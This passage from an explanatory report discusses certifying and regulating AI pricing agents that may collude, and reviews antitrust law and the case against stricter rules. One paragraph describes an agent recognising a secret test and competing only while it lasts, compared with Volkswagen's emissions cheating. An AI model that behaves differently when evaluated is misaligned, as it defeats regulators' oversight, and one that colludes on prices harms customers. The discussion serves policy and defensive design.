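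The proposed test would measure prices and profits in simulated markets where the competitive price is known. To pass, an agent would have to price close to that level, so an agent that overcharged would fail even if its own profit collapsed as a result. The agent would face copies of itself as well as opponents known to collude or compete. The test markets would be secret and change often, to prevent developers from training agents to pass. Approval would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and retraining the model or adding instructions would void it.

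A certificate would have to cover a pricing agent's instructions as well as its model, because rewording a few lines of the instructions was enough to change prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. This would be expensive, since firms revise their instructions often, and some let another model do it, so they might need a new test every few weeks.

An agent might also recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. The proposal compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests. It suggests looking inside the model for signs that the agent has recognised the test, but such checks would need to be reliable. After a firm deploys the approved agent, regulators could also run it on real market records and compare its prices with those it set in the test.

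Copying also makes enforcement harder. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could respond to a ban on one agent by changing it slightly and releasing it under a new name. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change to count as a different one. It is also hard to trace a collusive outcome to a particular part of the agent or episode in its training.

If the penalty falls on the firm that uses the agent, renaming the agent no longer helps the firm avoid it, because the firm keeps its legal identity and the profits whichever copy set the price. To decide whether the firm is at fault, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) suggests asking whether the firm could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the outcome. A firm that had tested its agent and recorded changes to it would be better able to answer than one that bought the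 agent and switched it on without doing either.

### What the law already covers

Most of these penalties apply only when a company breaks the law, and charging high prices is not in itself illegal. Violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires some kind of agreement. According to the OECD, Article 101, the European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices, applies only where there is some communication and a sense of mutual commitment. Companies may adapt to what their competitors do, or are expected to do, as long as they decide independently. Tacit collusion is therefore largely lawful in both the United States and the European Union, and the expected penalty for it is close to zero.

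Existing law already covers many uses of pricing software. In 2015 and 2016, American and British authorities brought cases against online poster sellers that had agreed on prices and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Under the European Commission's guidelines, competitors that subscribe to the same pricing tool may be exchanging information unlawfully if the tool uses their sensitive data. Japan's competition authority has said firms may break the law by using the same algorithm with a shared understanding that it will coordinate their prices, even if they never speak to each other.

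Rules are difficult to apply when two firms use separate agents, share no confidential data and still end up charging high prices. The OECD note describes tacit coordination by self-learning generative AI as hypothetical so far, and found no competition case dealing specifically with AI by November 2025. In a 2024 joint statement, the American, European and British authorities warned that algorithms could help competitors share sensitive information or fix prices. The warning covers familiar offences and does not make it unlawful for firms to set high prices independently.

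California has made cases about shared software easier to bring. Assembly Bill 325, signed in October 2025, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement in restraint of trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also lets a lawsuit go ahead if the alleged facts make a conspiracy plausible, even if they don't rule out independent action. But these bans cover only algorithms that two or more parties use, so the law does little about rivals with separate agents.

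In the same month, New York passed a law on software that collects rents or similar data from two or more residential landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord can break the law by knowingly or recklessly using such recommendations to set rents. This removes much of the need to prove that the landlords talked to each other, but only in rental housing and only for this kind of software.

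In 2018, Harrington proposed a broader legal change that would prohibit certain pricing algorithms because of how they behave. Investigators could examine the code or test the program in simulations. For language models, the evidence on written reasoning suggests that simulations would be more useful.

### The case against stricter rules

The law tolerates parallel pricing partly because competitors have good reasons to charge similar prices, such as a change in shared costs. A rule against high or similar prices would also be difficult to follow. A court can order firms to stop exchanging messages, but it cannot sensibly order them to ignore prices that every customer can see. To order them to charge the competitive price, it would have to calculate that price for every product and update it as costs changed.

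Mistaking competition for collusion would do harm. In the two-seller logit market, competing sellers charge 1.47 when a unit costs 1 and about 1.65 when it costs 1.20. A regulator who believed the cost was 1 when it was 1.20 would mistake the competitive price for substantial collusion. Firms at risk of such mistakes might cut quality or investment to keep prices low, or avoid useful software. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions could also discourage agents from cooperating in harmless ways.

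Some of the software helps customers. A ban on rent-pricing programs, for example, would have prevented the harm they did, but also the rent cuts they brought during slumps. Hiding prices would make it harder for sellers to detect undercutting, but also for customers to find the cheapest seller. Requiring agents to have an expensive certificate might leave small sellers with a few approved agents from large vendors, so more sellers would use the same models.

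Critics also object to holding software to a higher standard than people. A manager may legally watch a rival and decide not to start a price war, so punishing a firm whose program does the same seems arbitrary. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion by people only because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the difficulty of sustaining it.

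The evidence doesn't establish that software colludes more readily than people. Petrol chains in Perth coordinated for years under human management, while many AI agents compete or price so badly that they lose money. A better reason for treating software differently is that it can be tested. A regulator can run a saved copy of a pricing agent a thousand times against different rivals, which is impossible with a manager's decision. Such tests would be more useful in markets with few sellers and frequent price changes than as a requirement for every shop that automates its prices.
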